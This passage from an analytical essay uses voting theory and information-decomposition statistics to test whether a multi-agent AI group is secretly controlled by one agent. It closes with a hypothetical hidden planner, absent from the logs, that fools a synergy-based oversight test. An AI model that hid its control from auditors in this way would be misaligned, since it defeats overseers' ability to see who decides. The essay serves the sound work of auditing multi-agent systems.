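Kalai's result requires a balanced rule, in which each option wins half of its comparisons with any other. An AI system's rule may not be balanced if it has a default option, such as leaving software unchanged unless most agents want to act. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) removed the balance requirement and covered three or more options.

Mossel kept Arrow's independence condition and the assumption that members rank the options independently and at random. Two rules count as close if they give different results in no more than a chosen share of profiles, such as 10%. Mossel proved that, for the chosen share, there is a rate of cycles, above zero and the same for groups of every size, below which a rule must be close to one that never produces cycles. With many options, the share must be larger. A group therefore can't make cycles arbitrarily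 rare just by adding members.

Dictatorships never produce cycles, but neither do some rules that fix part of the ranking in advance. With three options, for instance, a group might always put *b* last and choose between *a* and *c* by majority. To detect such rules, a tester can check whether each option beats each of the others in a reasonable share of profiles. If so, and if cycles are rare enough, Mossel's theorem implies that the rule is close to a dictatorship.

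The main step in his proof shows how shared power creates cycles. Suppose one member has influence over the choice between *a* and *b*, and another over the choice between *b* and *c*. For some combinations of the other members' rankings, both will hold the deciding vote at once, each on its own pair. The two members' own rankings can combine in 36 ways, and at least one of those combinations must then produce a cycle. Mossel (2020) shows in his lecture notes, *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, that if both influences exceed ε, cycles occur in more than ε³/36 of profiles. This guarantee is weak in practice. For influences just under 0.375, it comes to about 0.15% of profiles, while the majority system actually produces cycles in 6.9%.

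Mossel's 2009 bound for all rules is much weaker. It guarantees a rate of cycles of exp(−*C*/ε²¹), where ε is the tolerance and *C* is a constant. For a tolerance of 10%, the exponent is −*C* × 10²¹, so the guaranteed rate is too small to matter to any tester.

Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, replaced the earlier bound with a cubic one. For three options, a rule that produces cycles in no more than *C* × ε³ of profiles, where *C* is a constant, must lie within ε of a rule that never produces them. To halve that distance, a tester needs a cycle rate one-eighth as high. Keller also showed that the cubic bound is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors.

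The rules that come close to this limit show how a group can be very coherent without a dominant member. Suppose a large group has the default ranking *b, c, a*. It never reverses *b* over *a*. It switches to *c* over *b*, or to *a* over *c*, only if a large supermajority demands it, and each of these reversals happens in 10% of random profiles. A cycle requires both reversals at once. Members who want one are less likely to want the other, so both happen in only about one profile in 400. The default therefore keeps the group coherent more than 99% of the time, although all its members have equal power.

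Keller's theorem shows how the distance from dictatorship shrinks as cycles become rarer, but a tester who observes a coherence rate of 98% can't use it to calculate how dominant any member is, because the constant *C* in his proof is extremely small. Keller notes that this value is probably far from the best possible.

Some of the theorem's assumptions can be relaxed. Mossel's lecture notes include an argument by Nisan that the theorem still holds if the group's choice between two options depends only slightly on how members rank the other options. This matters because an orchestrator that reads full reports is unlikely to satisfy independence exactly. The rankings also need not be equally likely, as long as each has some chance of occurring, but members must still form them independently of each other.

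### Fifty coherent profiles

The theorems give no usable number for a small group, so comparing specific systems is more informative. The following calculation is an illustration, not a finding about any real system.

Suppose a tester knows that a group is one of the four example systems and that its members all have consistent rankings. The tester presents fifty non-overlapping sets of three options, and the members rank each set independently and at random. The group's choices are coherent every time.

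The dictator system would produce this result with probability 1, the majority system with probability (67/72)⁵⁰, or about 2.7%, and the heavy-vote system with probability (623/648)⁵⁰, or about 14%. The result therefore favours the dictator system over the majority system by about 37 to 1, and over the heavy-vote system by about 7 to 1.

These ratios measure how far the tester should shift their opinion, not how likely each system is. If the tester began by thinking the majority system ten times as likely as the dictator system, fifty coherent profiles would leave the dictator system ahead by less than 4 to 1. The test is better at ruling out equal power than at distinguishing degrees of dominance. A ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of the dictator system would require 42 coherent profiles in a row against the majority system, but 77 against the heavy-vote system.

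The tester could not choose between the majority and vote-counter systems by observing more coherent profiles. If the tester considered workers as possible dictators too, more coherent profiles would not identify the dictator either, because a group that always followed one worker would be just as coherent as one that always followed its orchestrator.

Longer lists of options could make the test more sensitive. Mossel's lecture notes show that when a large group votes by majority on every pair, the probability of a consistent ranking of *k* options falls faster than exponentially, roughly as exp(−*k*^(5/3)), up to a constant factor in the exponent. A consistent dictator would still rank every list coherently.

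### Similar members and inconsistent dictators

The calculation depends heavily on members having independent preferences, which is doubtful for agents that run on the same language model. Suppose that all five members share one ranking in 80% of the sets and rank the options independently in the rest. The majority system is then coherent in 98.6% of profiles and the heavy-vote system in 99.2%. Fifty coherent profiles would favour the dictator system by only 2 to 1 over the majority system and 1.5 to 1 over the heavy-vote system. If the members always agreed, both ratios would be 1 and the test would provide no evidence.

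*A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (Koehler and Mossel, 2020) studies a model in which every voter is pulled towards agreement with all the others. With no pull, a large majority vote has the familiar rate of 91.2%. The rate rises with the strength of the pull and reaches 100% at a strength of 0.75. Beyond 0.75, cycles become exponentially rare as the group grows. Below it, a version of Mossel's theorem still holds, so some cycles remain unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to one that fixes an option's place. At a strength of 0.5, the rate is already 96.1%, as high as in the heavy-vote system with independent members. A tester who doesn't know how similar the members are therefore can't tell whether a rate of 96% reflects their similarity or the orchestrator's extra votes.

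The calculation also assumes a consistent dictator, but a group inherits the inconsistencies of the member that controls it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores for single models ranging from 0.957 for the small model Qwen 3 8B to 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models. If a dictator were coherent in 95.7% of profiles, its group would have only an 11% chance of passing all fifty tests. A perfect record would then favour the dictator system over the majority system by about 4 to 1 instead of 37 to 1. It would also slightly favour the heavy-vote system over the dictator system if the heavy-vote system's orchestrator were consistent.

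Other tests have found more cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) used language models to judge competing long-form answers to questions. GPT-4o's judgments formed cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. These are older models, and the rates aren't directly comparable with those of the example systems, because the test used particular sets of answers and excluded some triples that couldn't reveal a cycle. Still, a dictator that produced cycles in 12% or 15% of random profiles would make its group less coherent than a majority vote among five consistent members, and a tester would be wrong to take that low coherence as a sign of shared power.

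Such lapses need not be random. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* describes how GPT-OSS 20B, when forced to choose whom a runaway car should hit, chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred that the car hit the old woman rather than the athlete. Across seven models, no single ranking with random errors could account for the cycles, even when the question's wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

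The number of competing orderings also varied with the subject. Gemma 4 31B's choices fitted one ordering in the moral dilemmas, but the equivalent of about three when it compared jokes. If this model controlled a group, the group might therefore look like one agent in one test and a divided committee in another, even though the same model decided both times. To interpret the group's rate, a tester would need to give the same options to the suspected dictator alone and measure how often its choices form cycles.

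## How a group can be coherent without a dictator

A group that breaks one of Arrow's conditions can still be coherent, sometimes with power spread evenly among its members. In most of these arrangements, the group sometimes does something that a group under a dictator would not, and a tester can look for this.

### Members with similar preferences

Majority voting produces cycles only when members disagree in certain ways. Without those disagreements, the group is coherent under ordinary majority voting and needs no special rule. The best-known example is single-peaked preferences, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. The options lie along a line, and each member has a favourite and, on either side of it, likes options less the further away they are.

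Suppose three agents must decide by majority vote whether to test a patch for an hour (*a*), a day (*b*) or a week (*c*). An agent that favours an hour prefers a day to a week, and one that favours a week prefers a day to an hour, so no agent ranks *b* last. Any agent that prefers *a* to *b* must therefore rank the options *a, b, c*. If a majority prefers *a* to *b*, the group's ranking is then also *a, b, c*. Likewise, if a majority prefers *c* to *b*, the group's ranking is *c, b, a*. If neither majority exists, *b* beats both other options, so there is no cycle in this case either.

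Voters with single-peaked preferences can still disagree widely. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats the metrics in an AI benchmark as voters that rank the models. In one of its examples, each metric ranks a different model first, but the rankings are still single-peaked, and GPT-4-0613 beats each of the other models by two metrics to one.

In such a group, the majority follows the member in the middle, who can easily be mistaken for a dictator. If agents 1, 2 and 3 favour testing for an hour, a day and a week, the group tests for a day, which is agent 2's choice. If agent 2 then changes its choice to another length between an hour and a week, the group follows, as long as the other two don't change theirs. But if agent 1 switches to a week, the group tests for a week over agent 2's objection.

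Some limits on preferences still allow cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) mentions selfish people dividing a pie, who never prefer a smaller piece. Suppose three equally selfish agents must divide nine processors, and three proposals would give them, respectively, 6, 3 and 0; 0, 6 and 3; and 3, 0 and 6. Two agents prefer the second proposal to the first, two prefer the third to the second, and two prefer the first to the third.

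Shared preferences are a more reliable protection. If three of five agents always have the same ranking, they win every vote and the group adopts that ranking, even though none of them has more votes than anyone else. Shared preferences are therefore a serious alternative to the dictator explanation when several agents run on one model. But copies of a model may not share a ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports that Gemma 3 12B's choices fitted a single ordering in three of the four subjects tested, whereas DeepSeek-R1 14B's moral choices fitted the equivalent of nearly five orderings. If each copy of DeepSeek-R1 drew its own ordering, three copies could disagree as much as three different models.

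The encyclopedia also describes a committee member called Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits closest. On a three-member committee that votes by majority, Zelig and his neighbour always win. Zelig therefore meets the formal definition of a dictator if we count only the combinations of preferences that can arise, even though he just follows his neighbour. A language model that agrees with the last message it read could also meet the definition while only following others.

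A tester can give the members of a group conflicting goals to find out whether similar preferences explain its coherence. If agents 1, 2 and 3 receive goals that lead to the rankings *a, b, c*, *b, c, a* and *c, a, b*, a majority vote will produce a cycle, while a group with a dictator will stay coherent. Mild disagreement may not be enough to produce a cycle. In the testing example, at least one agent would have to rank a day's testing last, perhaps because it thinks this would delay the release without finding the difficult faults. The tester should also question each agent alone to check that it has adopted its goal.

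Holliday and Kelley (2021) point out in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* that similar preferences offer no practical solution for elections, since no constitution can reject everyone's ballots for failing a mathematical condition. That objection concerns the design of voting rules, so similar preferences can still explain why an existing group is coherent.

### Rules that score the whole list

Some voting rules avoid cycles by giving up independence. In the Borda count, each member gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. With three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Suppose three members rank the options *a, b, c* and two rank them *b, c, a*.

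| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents with *a, b, c* | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two agents with *b, c, a* | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The group ranks *b* first. The totals are numbers, so they always order the options, possibly with ties. But if someone withdraws *c* before the vote, *a* beats *b* by three points to two. A dictator with fixed preferences would not reverse the order this way, because a ranking that places *b* above *a* still does so without *c*.

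The tester has to withdraw *c* before the agents vote. If the group scores all three options and then deletes *c*, *b* stays ahead by 7 to 6. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, separates two requirements. Independence means that preferences about unavailable options don't affect the choice. Fixity means that the group chooses according to one preference relation, whatever options are available. A group that keeps its old scores violates independence, and one that rescores the remaining options violates fixity.

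With only two options, the Borda count is the same as majority voting, so asking about each pair in a fresh run can reveal cycles under the Borda count too. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Borda count turns the same ballots into the ranking C, B, A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, gives A, B, C. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, gives B, C, A. All three rankings are coherent, and none of the rules has a dictator.

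Holliday and Kelley argue that breaking independence can be reasonable. In their example, two of three voters prefer *a* to *b* in each of two profiles. In the first profile, everyone ranks *c* last, and the group can sensibly put *a* above *b*. In the second, the three rankings form Condorcet's cycle, so a rule that treats all voters and all options alike can't put *a* above *b* without also accepting the rest of the cycle. Holliday and Kelley think the amount of support the group should require to put *a* above *b* can depend on the other options.

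A reversal doesn't rule out a dictator, because a single model's preferences may also change with the list. Earlier research cited in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found that models' judgments vary with the order of the options and the baseline for comparison. A tester should therefore test the suspected dictator alone on both lists. If its preference between *a* and *b* stays the same, its preferences can't explain the group's reversal.

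### Groups that add up utilities

Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, which omit how strongly each member prefers one option to another. A group that has this information can add up its members' utilities and rank the options by their totals. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, a group has to do something equivalent. The members and the group must all be expected-utility maximisers who agree on the probabilities, and the group must be indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. The group's utility *W* is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

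*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + a constant

Under the indifference condition, two prospects that give every member the same utility also have the same group utility, so *W* depends only on the members' utilities. A coin flip between two prospects has a utility halfway between the utilities of those prospects, for each member and for the group. *W* must therefore map the midpoint between two sets of member utilities to the midpoint between the corresponding group utilities, and under these assumptions only a weighted sum plus a constant does that. The theorem doesn't apply to the duelling gentlemen because they disagree about who would win.

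In the next example, all the weights are 1, and the agents have the rankings that produced a cycle under majority voting.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Agent 3 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 19 | 13 |

The group's ranking is *b, a, c*, which no agent holds. The group's ranking also depends on how strong the agents' preferences are. If agent 1's utility for *b* drops from 9 to 5, its own ranking stays the same, but the total for *b* falls to 15 and the group ranks *a* first. A group with a dictator would change its ranking only if the dictator changed its own. A tester can therefore change how strongly an agent prefers an option, without changing that agent's ranking, and see whether the group's ranking changes.

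Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, because there is no common unit. Holliday and Kelley note that if utilities are comparable between people, rules based on their sum can satisfy both unanimity and independence. The designer of a multi-agent AI system can impose a scale by asking every agent for a score out of ten, but the same score may not mean the same thing to each agent. An agent that gives only 0s and 10s will affect the totals more than one that stays between 4 and 6.

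Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and one may be much larger than the rest. Suppose agent 1 has a weight of 100, two other agents have a weight of 1 each, and all utilities lie between 0 and 10. Together, the other two can shift the comparison between two options by at most 20, so they can overrule agent 1 only when its utilities for the options differ by less than 0.2. Agent 1 is not a dictator, but a tester would have to examine choices between options that agent 1 values almost equally to find that out.

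*From Debate to Decision* (2026) combines language-model agents' probabilities in a similar weighted sum, which makes the effect of each weight easy to measure. If an agent with a weight of 0.2 raises its probability for an answer by 10 percentage points and the others don't change theirs, the group's probability rises by 2 points.

A group can weigh its members' preferences without anyone choosing the weights. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, analyses agents that see one another's current positions and revise their own in rounds. Each agent moves towards the answers it prefers but is penalised for straying from an anchor. If the anchor is an average of the positions the agent observes, and the agent judges quality against a fixed standard, the whole network settles on the answer with the highest weighted sum of rewards.

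An agent's weight is its share of the network's long-run attention divided by its temperature, which sets the strength of the penalty. An agent gains weight if widely observed agents observe it, or if a low temperature lets it pursue its own preferences more strongly. One well-placed agent can therefore decide the outcome in a network of any size. Vojnović also tested this with three language models, each aligned to a different attribute of a dataset rated by people. The models reached the answer the formula predicts, whether one agent got its weight from its temperature or got the same weight from attention.

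In a smaller calculation, Vojnović gives a central agent a quarter of the attention and two other agents the rest. The central agent values the first of two answers at 6 and the second at 0, while the others value the first at 0 and the second at 1. With equal temperatures, the first answer scores 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 and the second 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so all three agents settle on the central agent's favourite. The central agent is not a dictator, though, because the result depends on how highly it values that answer. If it valued its favourite at 2 instead of 6, that answer would score only 0.5 and the group would settle on the other one.

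The outcome also changes if the agents compare answers with their neighbours' current answers instead of a fixed standard. Then only the probability of winning each comparison matters, and this can't exceed 1 however strong a preference is. In Vojnović's example, the two mild agents prevail under this rule.

### Reasoning from premises

A group can also avoid contradictions by voting on the premises of an argument and deducing the conclusion from the results. Suppose three agents agree to deploy a patch if and only if it is tested, reversible and urgent. They can vote on whether the patch meets each condition, then deploy it if and only if all three votes pass.

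| | Tested? | Reversible? | Urgent? | Deploy (if all three)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Agent 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Group, from premises | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each agent rejects a different premise, so all three oppose deployment. But each premise has the support of two agents, so the group accepts all of them and deploys the patch. The group's judgments are consistent, and no member shares them all.

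The drawback is that the group overrules a unanimous conclusion, which could be dangerous if each agent has noticed a real fault that the other two missed. The procedure also violates independence, because the decision to deploy depends on votes about other propositions.

A group with a dictator would always agree with the dictator, so one clear case in which the group disagrees with every member can rule them all out at once. The tester needs to know what each member, including the orchestrator, judged at the moment of decision. If the orchestrator had privately judged that the patch met all three requirements, it could have imposed this result on the other agents. If it only counted their votes on the premises and used the agreed policy to derive the result, it was not acting as a dictator.

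A group that reasons from premises can also reject a conclusion that most of its members support. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Philip Pettit discusses three judges who must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground, so a court that votes on the grounds refuses the retrial.

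Pettit also describes groups that check new judgments against their earlier commitments. Members vote on one question at a time, and if a vote contradicts what the group has already accepted, they must revise one or the other. In the simplest version, the group always keeps its earlier commitments.

The order of the questions can then determine the result. In the earlier patch example with two requirements, agent 1 says yes to everything, agent 2 only to "tested" and agent 3 only to "reversible". If the group votes on "tested" and then "reversible", it accepts both and must deploy, as agent 1 wants. If it votes on "deploy" and then "tested", it rejects the first and accepts the second, so it must conclude that the patch is not reversible, which is agent 2's view. If it votes on "deploy" and then "reversible", it ends up with agent 3's view.

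A tester who always asked the questions in one order could mistake any of the three agents for a dictator. The tester could expose the mistake by repeating the questions in another order, in a run with no memory of the first. A dictator with fixed judgments would give the same answers both times.

When a group ranks three or more options, giving up unanimity alone achieves much less. Holliday and Kelley cite a theorem by Murakami and Wilson that keeps independence and a complete, transitive group ranking, but replaces unanimity with the weaker condition that each option can beat every other under some combination of members' preferences. The group must then either follow one member's strict preferences or always reverse them. A group with a fixed list of priorities escapes this result because lower options on the list can never beat higher ones. A tester can recognise such a group by changing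 every member's preferences and checking that the group's ranking stays the same.

### Weaker forms of coherence

A group can be coherent in a weaker sense than Arrow required. If it prefers one option to another only when every member does, its preferences will be transitive but incomplete wherever the members disagree. John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) illustrates this with a committee whose two members must agree to any change of pizza. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. Both would trade a pizza with either topping for one with both toppings, but the committee won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni.

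The committee's attachment to whatever it already has is the observable sign that it has no dictator. A dictator with a strict preference would accept one of the two swaps. An indifferent dictator would accept either swap if it cost nothing, and would certainly accept one that came with a small bonus. The committee would still refuse, unless the bonus made up for the lost topping. No one can exploit the committee through a cycle of paid swaps, because its preferences contain no cycle.

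But a single agent can also have incomplete preferences. Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite set of options, and suggests that human behaviour may resemble such a committee's choices. His result makes real committees harder to identify from their behaviour. A refusal to swap in either direction is evidence against a dictator with a complete ranking, but a dictator with incomplete preferences could also refuse both swaps.

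Members who can bargain may also lose this attachment. In a later essay, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such a committee has an incentive to complete its preferences by making agreements in advance. Suppose one swap would lower the pepperoni lover's utility by 1 unit and raise the mushroom lover's by 5, and another would do the reverse. If the members voted on each swap separately, one of them would veto it, but an agreement to accept both would leave each member 4 units better off. The committee would then act more like a group that adds up its members' utilities.

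A group can instead keep its preferences complete and relax transitivity for ties, so that *a* may tie with both *b* and *c* even though *b* is above *c*. Gibbard (2014) proved in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* that Arrow's other conditions then lead to an oligarchy, a set of members whose shared preferences become the group's and whose disagreements leave the group indifferent. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are the oligarchs in a group of five, and they rank the options *a, b, c* and *b, c, a*. The group then puts *b* above *c* and treats the other two pairs as tied, whatever the other three agents want. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member, but an oligarchy can also include the whole group, giving everyone equal power.

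An even weaker requirement is that the group's strict preferences never form a cycle. *Some new impossibility theorems* (Ferejohn and Grether, 1977) describes a 1972 theorem by Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein about such groups. If the group also respects unanimity and independence, and any gain in support for an option breaks a tie in that option's favour, some member has a veto over every pair of options. When that member strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the group can't prefer *y* to *x*, although it may be indifferent.

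Without the rule about ties, a small group can avoid giving anyone a veto. Suppose five agents compare three options, and the group prefers one option to another only if at least four agents do. A cycle would need at least twelve votes, but five agents can supply only ten, as in the count for the majority system. No agent has a veto, because the other four can reach the threshold without it.

This protection disappears as the number of options grows. With five options, a cycle can have five links, and each agent's ranking can support four of them. Five agents can then supply twenty votes, which is enough for a cycle if four votes decide each pair. Only a requirement of unanimity would rule cycles out. Blair and Pollak (1982) proved a more general result for groups that never produce cycles and that satisfy Arrow's conditions on profiles, independence and unanimity. If such a group has more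 options than members, some member can veto a share of the pairs that approaches 100% as the number of options increases. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a group that works only from rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and members with vetoes.

A tester can distinguish a veto from a dictatorship by giving one agent a strict preference for *x* over *y* and everyone else the opposite preference. A dictator will get *x*, whereas an agent with only a veto may only get a tie. The tester must therefore let the group answer "no preference". If the group has to name an option and its software breaks ties in favour of *x*, an agent that can only block *y* will look like one that can impose *x*.

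## What records of a running system can show

A tester can't always give agents new goals or change the options. Sometimes the only evidence is a log of past runs, which may contain the agents' messages and votes as well as the group's decisions.

### How often the group agrees with one agent

The simplest statistic to compute from a log is how often the final decision matches one agent's own view. If there are two options and every agent votes at random, this match rate depends only on the agent's influence. An agent always matches the decision when its vote is decisive, and matches it half the time otherwise. An orchestrator with an influence of 0.875 therefore has a match rate of 0.875 + 0.125/2 = 93.75%.

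Agents doing real work rarely vote at random, because the evidence usually favours one answer. Suppose each agent independently picks the same option, such as approving a routine software change, 95% of the time. The orchestrator's match rate is then almost the same in all four example systems.

| System | Random votes | Each agent picks one option 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 100% | 100% |
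| Heavy-vote | 93.75% | 95.9% |
| Majority | 68.75% | 95.0% |
| Vote-counter | 50% | 94.9% |

The orchestrator in the vote-counter system has no vote, so its row compares the decision with its private opinion. A tester who found a match rate of about 95% could hardly tell whether the orchestrator had three votes, one or none.

Contested decisions are more informative. In 1,000 decisions of the second kind, all four workers would oppose the orchestrator about 41 times, and exactly three would oppose it about 9 times. A dictator would win all 50. An orchestrator with three votes would win only the 9, and one with a single vote would win none. However, if the log shows only the orchestrator's earlier view, an orchestrator that changed its mind will look as if the workers overruled it.

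Agreement also doesn't show that one agent affected another. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026) points out that agents can behave alike because they share training data, prompts or incentives. The paper instead measures how well one agent's internal activity predicts another's, and divides the group where these links are weakest. This can reveal subgroups, but the measure is symmetric, so it doesn't show which agent leads. A shared prompt can also create a link between agents that never interact.

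### Information that no single agent carries

Another approach is to look for something the members produce only together. It uses mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), which measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, divides the information that two agents' behaviour carries about an outcome into four parts: the information unique to the first agent, the information unique to the second, the redundant information that both carry, and the synergy, which is available only from the two together. The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If both bits are fair coin flips, either one alone carries no information about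 the result, but the two together determine it, so the full bit of information is synergy.

For two agents, the decomposition has three equations and four unknowns, so researchers must also define one part, usually redundancy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that some properties people want from such a definition are incompatible, and that no definition is best for every purpose.

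Synergy, the information available only from combinations of votes, looks like a natural test for the dictator confound. Suppose the votes are random. In the dictator system, the orchestrator's vote carries the whole bit of information about the decision. In the majority system, each of the five votes carries only about 0.10 bits, for a total of 0.52, so synergy is at least 0.48 bits. The heavy-vote system lies in between. The orchestrator's vote carries 0.66 bits and each worker's about 0.01, so synergy is at least 0.29 bits.

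Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, developed a related test for systems that change over time. The tester chooses a variable *V* that describes the whole group, such as its current decision, and computes:

*S* = *I*(*V* now; *V* later) − the sum over all agents of *I*(agent now; *V* later)

If *S* is positive, the group's present state predicts its future better than the agents' separate contributions added together. But *S* can be negative even in a group that has synergy, because the formula subtracts the same information several times if several agents carry it. In a simulation by Rosas and colleagues, ten birds circled the centre of their flock in a regular way. The centre's movement was easy to predict, but each bird's position also helped to predict it, and *S* was not positive.

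### Riedl's guessing groups

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied this test to groups of ten agents running on GPT-4.1. Each agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the group's size. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents that all react the same way tend to overshoot in one direction and then the other, so a group does better if its members adjust differently.

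Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended a binary search, in which an agent guesses the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, an occupation and a personality. The third prompt added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

For *V*, Riedl used the difference between the group's total and the target. Each agent's state was the difference between its guess and an equal share of the target. The main analysis sorted these values into high and low. Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled versions of the same data. One shuffle swapped guesses among agents within a round, which removes any stable roles. The other rearranged the data in time to disrupt the alignment between agents.

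After Riedl subtracted the typical score of the shuffled data, *S* tended to be above zero under all three prompts. The *p*-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce such a result, were 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the plain prompt, 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ for personas and 0.02 for the third prompt. However, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a *p*-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence therefore comes from pooling many groups, and we can infer little from it about any one of them.

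Because of the subtraction, a positive corrected score also shows only that a group scored higher than its shuffled versions, and *S* itself may still have been negative. *V* has only two levels, so *S* can't exceed 1 bit, yet corrected scores reached 4.9, which is possible only if the shuffled data scored far below zero. In short runs, chance patterns make each agent look more predictive than it is, and the formula subtracts this error ten times.

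A second test found significant synergy between pairs of agents in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the third prompt. But the third prompt was the only one under which the current guesses of three agents together predicted the group's later error (*p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Riedl concludes that groups with the plain prompt had synergy without coordination, and that the third prompt produced complementary roles directed at the shared goal. Synergy alone is weak evidence of a group agent, since it also appeared in groups that were mostly oscillating. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

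Some results depended on the analysis and the model used. Riedl repeated the pair test with three levels instead of two and compared the groups with simulated agents that followed the feedback without coordinating. Only groups with the third prompt then passed (*p* = 0.025). With a simpler correction for trends over time, the groups with the third prompt were the only ones that failed. Among four other models, the pooled test of *S* was significant for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3, but not for Llama 3.1 8B or Gemini 2.0 Flash, although Gemini's corrected scores were clearly above zero under two of the prompts.

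*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared other language models with groups of people in the same game. When told the size of the error, human groups corrected about 77% of it on average in the next round, while the models corrected about 139% and so tended to overshoot. This supports Riedl's description of groups that oscillate, but the study did not measure synergy, so it is not a replication of Riedl's main result.

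Their human data also suggest a problem with using *S* to look for dictators. In large groups, 19% of the people kept the same guess throughout a game, which made the total easier for the others to control. No language model did this. Suppose nine members of a group of ten keep the same guess so that the tenth can steer the total to the target. The tenth member's guess then determines *V*, and *S* can't be positive, even though the other nine are cooperating. The score would be the same if the tenth member were a dictator whom the others could not affect.

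Riedl's experiment was not designed to test the dictator confound. It had no orchestrator, and all ten agents contributed to the sum used as the group variable. In their later defence of the method, Riedl and Rosas say that the theory does not determine what counts as a part of the system, which outcome to predict or over what period. The choice of parts is crucial for a group with an orchestrator.

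### Dictators inside and outside the log

If one logged agent alone determines *V*, that agent's present state contains at least as much information about *V* later as *V* now does. The agent's term in the sum is therefore at least *I*(*V* now; *V* later). The other agents' terms can't be negative, so *S* can't be positive.

A reliably positive *S*, computed without the correction for shuffled data, therefore rules out each logged agent as the only source of *V*. This holds only if the log describes the agents in enough detail. For example, an agent's exact guess might determine *V* even though a record of only "high" or "low" does not.

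*S* can be positive even when one agent nearly always gets its way. If decisions in the example systems stay in force for the next round, *S* is 0 in the dictator system, 0.48 bits in the majority system, and 0.29 bits in the heavy-vote system, where the orchestrator is outvoted only when all four workers oppose it.

The argument fails if the dictator is missing from the log. Suppose a tester logs the workers' reports and the group's final decisions, but not the orchestrator's own state. The orchestrator ignores the reports and approves everything for weeks, then rejects everything for weeks. Each decision predicts the next, while the workers' reports predict nothing, so *S* is positive. The tester would conclude that the group has synergy, even though the orchestrator alone makes the decisions.

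Rosas and colleagues warn about this kind of false result. They require *V* to depend only on the logged parts at the same moment, apart from random noise. The orchestrator's decisions fail this requirement because they do not depend on the workers' reports, but a hidden decider can satisfy it.

### The hidden planner

The following counterexample is hypothetical. Two agents each send one bit per round to a program, which releases a piece of software if the bits differ and holds it back if they match. At the start of each run, a planner that does not appear in the log chooses "hold" or "release" with equal probability and keeps to that choice throughout the run.

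In every round, the planner flips a coin and gives the result to agent 1 as a bit. It gives agent 2 the same bit if the command is "hold" and the opposite bit if the command is "release". Both agents pass on the bits they receive.

| Planner's command | Coin | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Group's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | Hold |
| Hold | 1 | 1 | 1 | Hold |
| Release | 0 | 0 | 1 | Release |
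| Release | 1 | 1 | 0 | Release |

Under either command, each agent sends 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so its bit alone carries no information about the group's present or future decisions. The two bits together determine the present decision, and the next decision is the same because the command doesn't change. Across many runs, *I*(*V* now; *V* later) is 1 bit and both agents' terms are 0, so *S* is 1 bit, the highest value possible with two options, even though the planner makes every decision.

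The same thing can happen within one long run. If the planner reverses its command in 1% of rounds, *S* is still about 0.92 bits.

Shuffled controls would not expose the planner. Exchanging the two agents' bits within a round would not change the decision, so this control would show only that the agents have no distinct roles. Shifting one agent's record in time relative to the other's would destroy the pattern. A tester would correctly infer that the synergy depends on how the two agents' bits line up, but might not suspect that a planner had lined them up.

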